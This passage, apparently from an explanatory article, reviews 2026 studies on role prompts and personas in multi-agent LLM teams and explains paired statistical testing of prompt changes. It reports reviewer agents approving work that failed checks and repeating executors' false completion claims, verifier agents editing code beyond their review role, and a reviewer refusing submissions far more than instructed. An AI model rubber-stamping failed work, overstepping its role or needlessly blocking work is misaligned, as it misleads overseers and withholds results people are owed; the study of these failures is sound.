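Without roles, the agents mostly stopped specializing, and each solved the whole problem. The same happened with the other two models. Part of this change must come from the new prompt, which asked every agent for an answer.

Losing specialization didn't make the first answers less accurate. For gemma-4, the difference in first-pass accuracy was zero, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 percentage points either way. The difference was also close to zero for Llama, and gpt-oss did 5 points better without roles.

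Teams without roles recovered from wrong answers more often than teams with roles in all five combinations of model and subject. In maths, both gemma-4 teams got the same 236 problems wrong at first. The team without roles recovered on 89 of these where the team with roles did not, and the reverse happened on 4. The gap was smaller in science, where gemma-4 recovered 41.9% of the time without roles and 25.4% with them. When the researchers repeated the run without roles, this difference in science fell just short of statistical significance.

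### The reviewer's gate

The team with roles recovered less often mainly because its reviewer blocked submissions. On the maths problems that gemma-4 first got wrong, the team with roles submitted an average of 1.27 answers per run, compared with 3.20 for the team without roles. In 84 of its 316 runs on these problems, the team with roles submitted nothing, so it received no feedback.

The instruction to send work back after a wrong answer explains only 19% of the reviewer's refusals. More than half of the refusals came before the first submission. In later cycles where the prompt allowed approval, the reviewer still refused 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the third agent in the team without roles. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent told to criticize will look for flaws.

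More submissions can raise recovery even if the team gets no better at correcting mistakes. If each new attempt has a probability q of being right, and the attempts are independent, then

recovery after m new attempts = 1 − (1 − q)^m

With q at 30%, one new attempt gives a recovery rate of 30% and three give about 66%.

To test this explanation, the researchers kept the role prompts unchanged but submitted the team's answer after every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. On 400 maths problems with gemma-4, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. The team without roles recovered 54.9% of the time on the same problems, which was not significantly different from 61.3%. This suggests that the reviewer's power to block submissions, not the division of work, caused most of the gap for this model.

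Teams with roles may use each piece of feedback slightly better. In another comparison, the researchers cut short each run without roles once it had received as many verdicts as the matching run with roles. The difference in recovery shrank to 0.9 percentage points in favour of roles, with an interval from −1.4 to +3.3. Correcting a flaw in how the software recorded answers raised the difference to a small but significant 2.9 points. However, a run that ends after one wrong verdict can't recover, so most of gemma-4's pairs were automatically tied.

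### When deleting the roles also deletes the feedback

Each role prompt had a slot for the evaluator's feedback, so deleting the prompts would also have deleted the feedback. In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues avoided this by adding the feedback to the shared history. They also ran a version without the feedback to see how misleading the result would be.

On the maths problems, the gemma-4 team without roles recovered 60.9% of the time with feedback and 5.1% of the time without it. Without feedback, it never changed its answer in 84.5% of the runs that began with a wrong one. The team with roles recovered 22.2% of the time, which is more than four times the 5.1% rate but well below the 60.9% rate.

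If a tool-using agent's harness inserts test results or error messages through a role template, removing the template can easily remove that feedback too. A developer who removes the template should check that each agent still receives the same information, because counting calls and tokens would not reveal the missing feedback.

### Limits of the comparison

The evaluator had access to the correct answer, and agents can rarely consult anything like that in real work. It also ended each run at the first correct answer, so a team could never spoil a correct answer by revising it. A wrong submission only used up part of the budget. When a submission can't be undone, a strict reviewer may be worth having even if the team learns less.

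A coding agent's tests can partly replace the evaluator, because running them usually takes few resources and is reversible. These results suggest letting the executor run tests without the reviewer's permission and requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

The two most informative results come from the team with feedback but no roles and the run with forced submissions. Both are exploratory, because Yang and colleagues added these tests after fixing their original plan. The forced-submission result covers one model and one run. The agents also had no tools and made at most 18 calls, excluding retries, so even the longest runs were short compared with the work many agents do.

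Enforcing the roles more strictly didn't solve the problem. In one version, the planner had to reply in a format with no field for an answer, and software rejected messages that broke the rules. Llama's recovery rose from 1.4% to 13.9%, but 8% to 17% of runs never finished because the models kept producing invalid messages. Final accuracy changed by −2.3, −0.5 and +1.8 percentage points for the three models, and only the 2.3-point loss was significant. Counting only the finished runs would misleadingly show gains for every model, a problem that also arose in the bioinformatics test with long profiles.

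### Reviewers that approve too much

Reviewers can also be too lenient. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested teams on tool-using tasks such as repairing software and data pipelines. The planner could read the full requirements but not edit files. The executor could edit files but saw only a summary of the requirements. A verifier could read both the requirements and the executor's work, and gave the final verdict.

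When verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the automatic checks, they approved it 49% of the time. The rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some verifiers never looked at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete. In a test with Gemini 3 Flash on 155 tasks, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 percentage points.

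A reviewer's title therefore doesn't determine how strict it will be. The reviewer in the maths study blocked too many answers, while these verifiers let too many failures through. Developers can compare a reviewer's decisions with the results of automatic checks to see whether it is too strict or too lenient.

Kim and colleagues also compared roles that existed only in prompts with roles that file permissions enforced. Pass rates did not differ significantly, but verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times with prompts alone, compared with 72 times under enforcement. A prompt that tells an agent only to review may not stop it from doing the executor's job.

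On average, the Gemini team scored 0.5 points higher than a single agent with full access, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst, but about 7 to 10 points lower on the three-fifths where the single agent did best. Chance probably exaggerates this pattern, because the researchers grouped the tasks by the same single-agent scores that they compared with the team's. Tasks where the single agent was unlucky would tend to fall into the lowest group and make the team look more helpful than it was.

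### Teams of disagreeable agents

A reviewer's usefulness might also depend on its personality. A critical agent could keep a team from settling on a bad idea, but also from agreeing on anything. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) made whole teams disagreeable by adding a line to each agent's system prompt that described the agent as very unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic.

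Teams of three agents wrote small games, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs bargained over the price of a product. A judge model counted the milestones that each coding or research team reached. For bargaining, the table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Task | Model | Baseline | Disagreeable | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
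| Coding | Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Coding | DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Research | GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Research | Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Research | DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Research | Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| Bargaining | GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% |
| Bargaining | DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% |
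| Bargaining | Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 10% |

In coding, only Grok-3's drop was statistically significant. Keluskar and colleagues argue that bad communication does less harm in coding because a program has to meet the same formal requirements however rudely the agents talk. That is plausible, but the test had only five coding tasks, and milestones fell by 14% to 27% in three of the four models. A larger test might well have found harm in more than one model. DeepSeek's coding baseline is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists it as 10.7.

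Research suffered more clearly. GPT-4o's milestones fell by two-thirds, and Grok-3 and DeepSeek also did significantly worse. Claude did about as well as before.

Words such as "unkind" and "harsh" might cause trouble because they are hostile, whatever trait they describe. One test of this used a neutral description of an agent that is direct, independent-minded, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. GPT-4o regained most of its lost research score, while Grok-3's and DeepSeek's scores barely improved. In bargaining, deals were still less than half as common as at baseline. Hostile wording therefore explains part of the harm, to a degree that depends on the model. However, the neutral version also leaves out selfishness and distrust, so it changes the trait as well as the tone.

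GPT-4o agents prompted to be disagreeable almost never accepted an offer from the other side, but they still moved away from their own opening offer in 90% of negotiations, close to the baseline of 95%. With a direct instruction never to accept, agents moved in only 63%, so the disagreeable персона did more than imply an order to refuse. A lower deal rate isn't always a worse result, because a good negotiator should reject a bad price and the rate doesn't measure the quality of the terms.

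A small pilot put one disagreeable agent in an otherwise normal team. On research tasks, the GPT-4o team reached 9.7 milestones when that agent went first and 4.2 when it went second. Keluskar and colleagues recommend limiting disagreeableness to a critic in the first position, but the other results give this advice mixed support. DeepSeek teams did better when the disagreeable agent went third in coding and second in research, and no position beat the baseline for any model.

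### Roles that agents choose themselves

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared letting agents choose their own roles with having a coordinator assign them. When agents chose their own roles, 16 of them worked one after another. Each saw the finished work of the earlier agents, then chose a role or decided not to contribute. When roles were assigned, one agent gave them to the rest, which then worked at the same time.

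A judge model scored accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use from 1 to 4 each. The quality score is the total divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 with self-chosen roles and 0.767 with assigned ones, a difference of under two points out of 16. DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5 gained about as much from self-chosen roles.

The freedom to choose a role may have had little to do with this, because the agents that chose their roles could also read and build on earlier work, and the others couldn't. In a closer comparison, eight agents worked with either free or fixed roles. Claude scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. Dochkina concludes that weaker models need more structure, but one small gain and one somewhat larger loss are weak evidence for a general rule. The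 tasks were also artificial, and judge models can favour long or confident answers.

### Labels that divide a team

Telling agents who their teammates are can make cooperation harder. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) built groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families, such as Gemma and Qwen. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In another, they had to agree on which agents to remove. Each agent could message two others per round, and neither game rewarded loyalty to a model family.

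When the prompts showed each agent's model family, agents agreed more with others in the same family and the groups split into factions. The average success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and the groups used 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens. In a similar test with difficult science questions, agents also gave fewer correct answers.

The labels caused the split, rather than similarities between the models. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that each named the wrong model family, the factions mostly followed the false labels. Arbitrary colour names also produced factions.

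These labels are a kind of identity, but they are not job roles. In the usual team of three, no two agents share a job title, so the same kind of faction couldn't form around titles. A large team with several "engineers" and several "reviewers" might split by title, but Del Giudice and colleagues didn't test this. Developers who mix models can avoid factions based on model names by keeping those names out of the agents' prompts and recording them elsewhere.

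### The case for roles

In *AgentForge*, Kumar, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported one of the largest gains from a team with roles. A planner reads the bug report and relevant files, a coder writes the change, and a tester writes tests for it. The software runs these tests in an isolated environment, and a debugger gets up to three attempts to repair any failure. A critic then gives the final verdict. GPT-4o plays every role.

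AgentForge solved 40% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 14% for a single GPT-4o call. The researchers then removed one agent at a time and reran the first 100 tasks.

| Version | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full team | 42 |
| Without critic | 38 |
| Without debugger | 31 |
| Without tester | 28 |
| Without planner | 19 |
| Single call | 14 |

These results show that parts of the process matter, but removing an agent takes away much more than its role. Without the tester, the team can't run its new tests or repair the code when they fail. Without the planner, the process shrinks to a single coding step. The critic accounts for only four tasks, which could be chance, and it doesn't edit the code. To isolate the effect of the roles, the researchers would have to keep every call, tool and test result and replace the role prompts with generic ones, as Yang and colleagues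 did.

A job title alone may add little. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) gave GPT-4o mini job titles such as "Data Scientist" for data-analysis tasks. On one dataset of Yelp data, the model scored the same 41.9 out of 100 with no title and with each of four titles. When it was given a procedure written by an expert, it scored 96 without a title and 100 with one. Adding a title to the procedure also helped slightly on some other datasets, but on one it made no difference or lowered the score. AgentForge's gain may likewise come mainly from its procedure.

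Removing an agent can help a team. *Agents that Matter* (2026) ranked the agents in various teams and removed the highest-ranked one. Success rose in 83% of the settings, by 6.4 percentage points on average, and token use usually fell. On one planning benchmark, however, two kinds of team got steadily worse as they lost agents.

### Comparing teams and single agents at equal cost

Kumar and colleagues did not hold the budget equal. AgentForge cost about 2.7 times as much per task as the single call, which had no tools and no second attempt. Suppose a developer spent the same money on 2.7 independent single calls and could always recognize a correct answer. The success rate would be

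1 − (1 − 0.14)^2.7 ≈ 33%

Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. The extra spending alone therefore probably doesn't explain the rise to 40%, but running tests and finding the relevant files might. The researchers also tested a single agent that could read files, write code and run tests. It solved only 12%, which favours the team, but it was limited to ten steps and they don't report its cost.

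Coordination can use many tokens even when the agents do little work. Orogat and colleagues had four agents plan a trip in two frameworks, with the same model and tools. The framework that ran a fixed sequence of steps used 4 calls and 138 input tokens, while the one in which agents delegated work according to their roles used 7 calls and 2,677 input tokens.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same cap on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested four models on questions that require several linked facts. One team had a solver, a fact extractor, a sceptic and a second solver, and another model combined their work. Another team had several agents without special roles and a judge that picked the best answer. The table gives average accuracy.

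| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Team with roles | Team without roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The team with roles beat the single agent only at the smallest token cap, which left the models almost no tokens for reasoning. It also beat the team without roles at the lower caps. This is some evidence that roles help, but the two teams also combined their answers differently and used different amounts of randomness. By the 10,000-token cap, all three methods were about equally accurate, and the single agents used far fewer tokens than the teams.

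Yang and colleagues cite a similar result from Dylan and colleagues (2026), who held the total number of calls fixed. A team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic did no better than a single agent, even after software had optimized both.

A team can still be worth its cost if different models suit different jobs. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a team with a planner, a verifier and an executor was up to 9.4% more accurate than the best two-agent team at a comparable cost per task. Teams that mixed models had the best combinations of cost and accuracy. The researchers varied which model did each job, so the results support dividing work between models but don't show that the wording of the roles matters.

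Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents pass to each other. If the agents produce M from C alone, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the original context did, and a poor summary may lose some. A single agent that used its context perfectly would therefore do at least as well as agents that see only the messages.

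This argument doesn't cover outside information, such as a test result or an evaluator's verdict. It also assumes the model uses its whole context well. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a team that worked in sequence did better than the single agent. A long transcript full of failed attempts might also mislead a single agent, but the single agent still did better in a milder test that added irrelevant sentences to the context.

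## How large a test would detect a persona effect?

Developers can't learn from published studies whether a role helps their own agent on their own tasks, so they may have to test it themselves. Under fairly typical conditions, reliably detecting a 3-point difference in success rate takes about 1,300 tasks, and a 10-point difference takes about 115. Many agent benchmarks have 50 to 500 tasks, which can be enough to detect a large persona effect but is usually too few to detect a small one.

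### Running both prompts on the same tasks

A developer should run each comparison prompt on the same tasks. Otherwise one prompt might do worse only because it got harder tasks. Using the same tasks also pairs the results, as in this invented example with 200 tasks.

| | Solved without the role | Failed without the role |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the role | 98 | 20 |
| Failed with the role | 10 | 72 |

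The agent solved 118 tasks (59%) with the role and 108 (54%) without it. Both prompts succeeded or both failed on 170 tasks, so only the other 30, which statisticians call discordant, provide evidence about which prompt is better.

McNemar's test, the standard method for paired successes and failures, uses only the discordant tasks. If the role made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to favour either prompt, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

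z = (20 − 10) / √(20 + 10) = 1.83

This gives a p-value of 0.07, above the usual 5% threshold, so the 5-point lead is not statistically significant.

Ignoring the pairing would make the test much less sensitive. If the 59% and 54% came from separate sets of tasks, their difference would have a standard error of 5.0 points, compared with 2.7 for the paired results. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared models on a public leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needed less than half the number of questions given by the usual unpaired formula.

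Pairing results by prompt can also change the conclusion. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), one agent had 21.4% of its reports accepted and another had 9.5%. But among the 70 prompts where every agent received a grade, the number where only the first agent's report was accepted equaled the number where only the second's was. No whole number of reports out of 70 gives 9.5%, so the acceptance rates probably cover a different set of prompts.

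Different versions of McNemar's test can disagree near the threshold. For the invented table, the p-value is 0.068 with the ordinary version above, 0.099 with an exact version and 0.071 with a compromise called mid-p. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The exact test was too cautious, with a false alarm rate that never exceeded 3.7%. The ordinary test's rate sometimes rose slightly above 5%, while mid-p's never did. Mid-p was also almost as good as the ordinary test at finding real differences. Developers should choose a version before seeing the results.

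The exact test needs at least six discordant tasks to reach significance, as in the earlier ALFWorld example, and the mid-p test needs five. If the baseline fails only four tasks, no role can show a significant improvement. Sethi (2026) admits in *Consistency Is Not Correction* to missing this in a study of methods for replacing an agent's doubtful answers, where one comparison had only four wrong answers to begin with. Counting the baseline's failures first would have revealed the problem.

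### Calculating the number of tasks

The required number of tasks depends on the difference the developer wants to detect and the share of tasks that are discordant. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions* provides a formula from Connor (1987). For a 5% significance level and 80% power, it is

n = ((1.960 × √s + 0.842 × √(s − d²)) / d)²

where s is the discordant share and d is the difference in success. Power is the chance that the test will find a difference of size d if it exists. With 15% of tasks discordant and a difference of 3 points,

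n = ((0.759 + 0.325) / 0.03)² ≈ 1,306

The table shows how quickly the number falls for larger differences.

| Difference to detect | 10% of tasks discordant | 15% discordant | 25% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,306 | 2,178 |
| 5 points | 312 | 469 | 783 |
| 10 points | 77 | 116 | 194 |

A discordant share of 15% is realistic for coding agents. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 bug-fixing tasks, with and without a simulated user who made faulty edits during the work, and took the majority result of three runs. On average, 16% of tasks were discordant, meaning that the model solved them in only one of the two conditions. The share ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 28% for Qwen3-Coder. GLM 5.1 lost 25 tasks and gained 16 when the user interfered, a net drop of 4.5 percentage points that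 was not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p of about 0.16). A role sentence is a much milder change and might produce fewer discordant tasks.

The next table applies the formula in reverse, assuming that 15% of tasks are discordant.

| Test | Tasks | Smallest difference found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 500 | 4.8 points |
| SWE-bench Lite (software bugs) | 300 | 6.2 points |
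| Kassis's bioinformatics problems, one run each | 60 | 14 points |
| ALFWorld in AgentBench (household tasks) | 50 | 15 points |
| Tan and colleagues' sample from SWE-Bench Pro | 25 | None, with only about 4 discordant tasks |

*SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on their authority, reports similar figures for its comparisons. With 45 tasks per comparison, the smallest detectable difference ranges from about 18 to 42 points, depending on how many tasks have different outcomes under the two conditions.

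*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that an effect smaller than these limits can still reach significance, but a test will miss it more often. When a small test does detect such an effect, it overestimates the effect's size. On 60 tasks, the exact test needs a lead of at least six tasks, or 10 points, to reach significance, so a role that really adds 3 points could reach it only by appearing to add at least 10.

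Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut, which is to take the sample size from a calculator for unpaired tests and multiply it by one minus the correlation between the two prompts' results. With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala tried, this gave about half the correct number of tasks. For example, it gave 515 tasks instead of 1,028 for comparing success rates of 65% and 60% at a correlation of 0.3.

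Detecting a 1-point effect at 15% discordance would take almost 12,000 tasks, far more than any of these benchmarks contain. But a role's benefit should be easier to detect if it compounds over many steps. In the earlier 50-step example, a gain of half a point per step raised success by 11 points. Detecting that would take about 95 tasks at 15% discordance. Even if which tasks the agent solved were completely random, so that about half were discordant, it would take only about 320. A standard coding benchmark is therefore large enough to test the compounding argument.

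### What repeated runs add

Running each task several times reduces the noise from an agent that succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. It also allows the developer to calculate pass^k. But repeats can't show how the persona would do on other tasks. With n tasks and m runs of each task per prompt,

variance of the average difference = (T + R/m) / n

where T is how much the persona's true effect varies between tasks, and R is the chance variation between runs. Repeats reduce only the second part. The table uses invented values of 0.02 for T and 0.13 for R.

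| Design | Runs per prompt | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, once each | 100 | 3.9 points |
| 100 tasks, 3 times each | 300 | 2.5 points |
| 100 tasks, 10 times each | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 tasks, once each | 1,000 | 1.2 points |

With only 100 tasks, no number of repeats would bring the standard error below 1.4 points. New tasks are therefore the better use of extra runs, but a developer who has only 60 suitable tasks can still gain a lot from repeats. In Kassis's bioinformatics test, 27% of the problems changed outcome at least once over three baseline runs. The first run alone gave a 95% interval for the profile's effect of −23.3 to 0 points, and the third run alone showed a tie. Averaging all three runs gave a narrower interval of −16.7 to −3.3 points.

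A test still needs repeated runs when the temperature is set to zero. At that setting the model always chooses the most probable token, but the calculated probabilities can vary slightly depending on which other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, a small rounding difference can change the choice, and everything after it may change too. An agent could then run a different command and get a different result to react to.

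Running the baseline against itself shows how many discordant tasks arise without any change of prompt. Yang and colleagues ran two versions of a team at temperature zero that were identical until the evaluator's first verdict, yet the first verdicts differed on 102 of 1,598 problems (6.4%). In Sethi's study, the whole improvement on a set of arithmetic problems came from one problem, to which the model had given different answers when asked the identical question at temperature zero.

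### Calculating an interval from repeated runs

Three runs on each of 60 tasks are not 180 independent results, because a hard task tends to be hard every time. A bootstrap deals with this by resampling whole tasks:

1. For each task, calculate the success rate with the persona minus the success rate without it.
2. Draw 60 tasks at random from the 60, allowing repeats, and keep all the runs of a task together.
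3. Average the differences for the tasks drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

McNemar's test doesn't apply to success rates averaged over several runs. Kassis used a sign-flip test instead, which randomly swaps the two prompts' labels within each task and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

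Tasks can also be related to each other. In Tan and colleagues' sample, 101 of the 200 tasks came from one project, Django, so a persona that happened to suit Django would look good on half the test. Resampling whole projects accounts for this, but it becomes unreliable with few groups, and Kassis resampled individual questions when there were fewer than eight groups. Since Tan and colleagues' sample has ten projects and half the tasks are from Django, reporting Django separately would also make sense.

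### Testing many personas at once

If a developer runs independent tests at the 5% level on ten personas that have no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The first p-value above its limit and all later ones count as non-significant.

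Suppose five personas have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300. The first three limits are 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.0167. The first two p-values are below their limits and the third is above its limit, so two personas remain significant, compared with four before the correction.

Kassis made 36 comparisons between the matching profile and the other prompts on single questions. Four had 95% intervals that excluded zero, three against the profile and one in its favour. None of the 36 was significant after Holm's correction within each set of questions.

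The correction requires larger tests. With ten personas, the first limit is 0.005, which raises the number of tasks needed to detect a 10-point difference from 116 to about 197. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for hidden biases in models, used a much stricter limit of about 0.001. Even with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, the smallest differences it could reliably detect were 4 to 5 points. Researchers can use fewer tasks by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as exploratory, or by picking the best persona on one set of tasks and testing it on another.

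### Runs that don't finish

Developers need rules for unfinished runs before the test starts, because a persona can affect which runs finish.

| What happened | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| The agent reached its token, time or call limit | Count a failure |
| The software couldn't read the answer | Count a failure, unless the harness would normally ask the agent to try again |
| The connection or the provider failed | Run it again, with the same maximum number of attempts for every prompt |
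| The result is still missing after those attempts | Count a failure, and also report the best and worst possible results |

Under these rules, a wrong answer should never be a reason for another run. Running the prompts in random order also helps, because an outage is then less likely to affect only one of them.

Dropping unfinished runs can reverse a result, as in this invented example.

| | Baseline | Profile |
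|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 200 | 200 |
| Runs finished | 190 | 160 |
| Tasks solved | 114 | 104 |
| Success, all tasks | 57% | 52% |
| Success, finished runs only | 60% | 65% |

The profile is 5 points worse on all tasks but appears 5 points better when the developer drops the unfinished runs. A similar reversal happened with Yang and colleagues' enforced roles.

After all the retries, technical faults had left 42 baseline answers missing across the nine sets of questions, and none with the profile. Kassis calculated the best and worst cases for the missing answers, which put the profile's average effect between −1.1 and −0.1 points, so they couldn't have turned the small average loss into a gain.

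### Showing that a role makes no difference

A non-significant result doesn't show that two prompts are equally good, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how models store memories, found an effect of 0.009 on its scale, but the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 0.033. Its result is consistent with either a small real effect or no effect, and telling them apart would take roughly 10 to 15 times as many items.

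To show that a role makes no practical difference, a developer first has to decide how large a difference in success rate would matter. This margin can be based on costs. If a profile adds $0.10 to each task and a failed task costs $5 of someone's time, the profile must prevent two failures per 100 tasks to pay for itself, so the margin is 2 percentage points. A role sentence costs almost nothing, so its margin might instead be the largest drop in success rate the developer could accept.

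The developer then compares the interval with the margin. These examples use a margin of 3 points.

| Interval for the role's effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +4 to +9 points | The role helps enough to matter |
| +0.5 to +2.5 points | The role helps, but too little to matter |
| −2 to +2 points | Any effect is too small to matter |
| −4 to +6 points | The test was too small to tell |

The usual standard for equivalence is that the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. If the role truly has no effect and 15% of tasks are discordant, a test needs about 1,430 tasks to have an 80% chance of meeting that standard with a 3-point margin. Kassis does not claim equivalence, but the single-question results for the profile, with a 95% interval of −1.5 to +0.2 points, would have met the standard if a 2-point margin had been chosen beforehand.

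An interval can also look more precise than it is. In one of Kassis's side tests, the baseline and the profile gave the same result on all 87 chemistry questions. The bootstrap interval was 0 to 0, because resampling can't produce a difference that isn't in the data. The true share of questions with different results could still be as high as about 3%.

The plan should state the margin, the number of tasks, the main comparison and the rules for unfinished runs. Kassis saved a plan about 35 minutes before the first main run and later listed every departure from it. Software can enforce some of the plan's rules. In *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models' fairness, the analysis program labels any group of fewer than 25 pairs an insufficient sample and does not run a significance test on it. *Qistas* also increased one test from 30 pairs to 50, based on a power calculation, before collecting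 any data.

### What to report

For each prompt, a useful report includes:

- **Success:** the share of all tasks solved, the number that only this prompt solved, and the difference from the baseline with its interval.
- **Consistency:** pass^k, with the number of runs per task, and the share of tasks whose outcome changed between runs.
- **Adherence:** the scores by rule and by run.
- **Stops at limits:** separate counts for token, time and call limits, with unreadable answers and lost connections listed apart from these.
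- **Tokens and cost:** totals that include failed runs and retries, and the cost per solved task.
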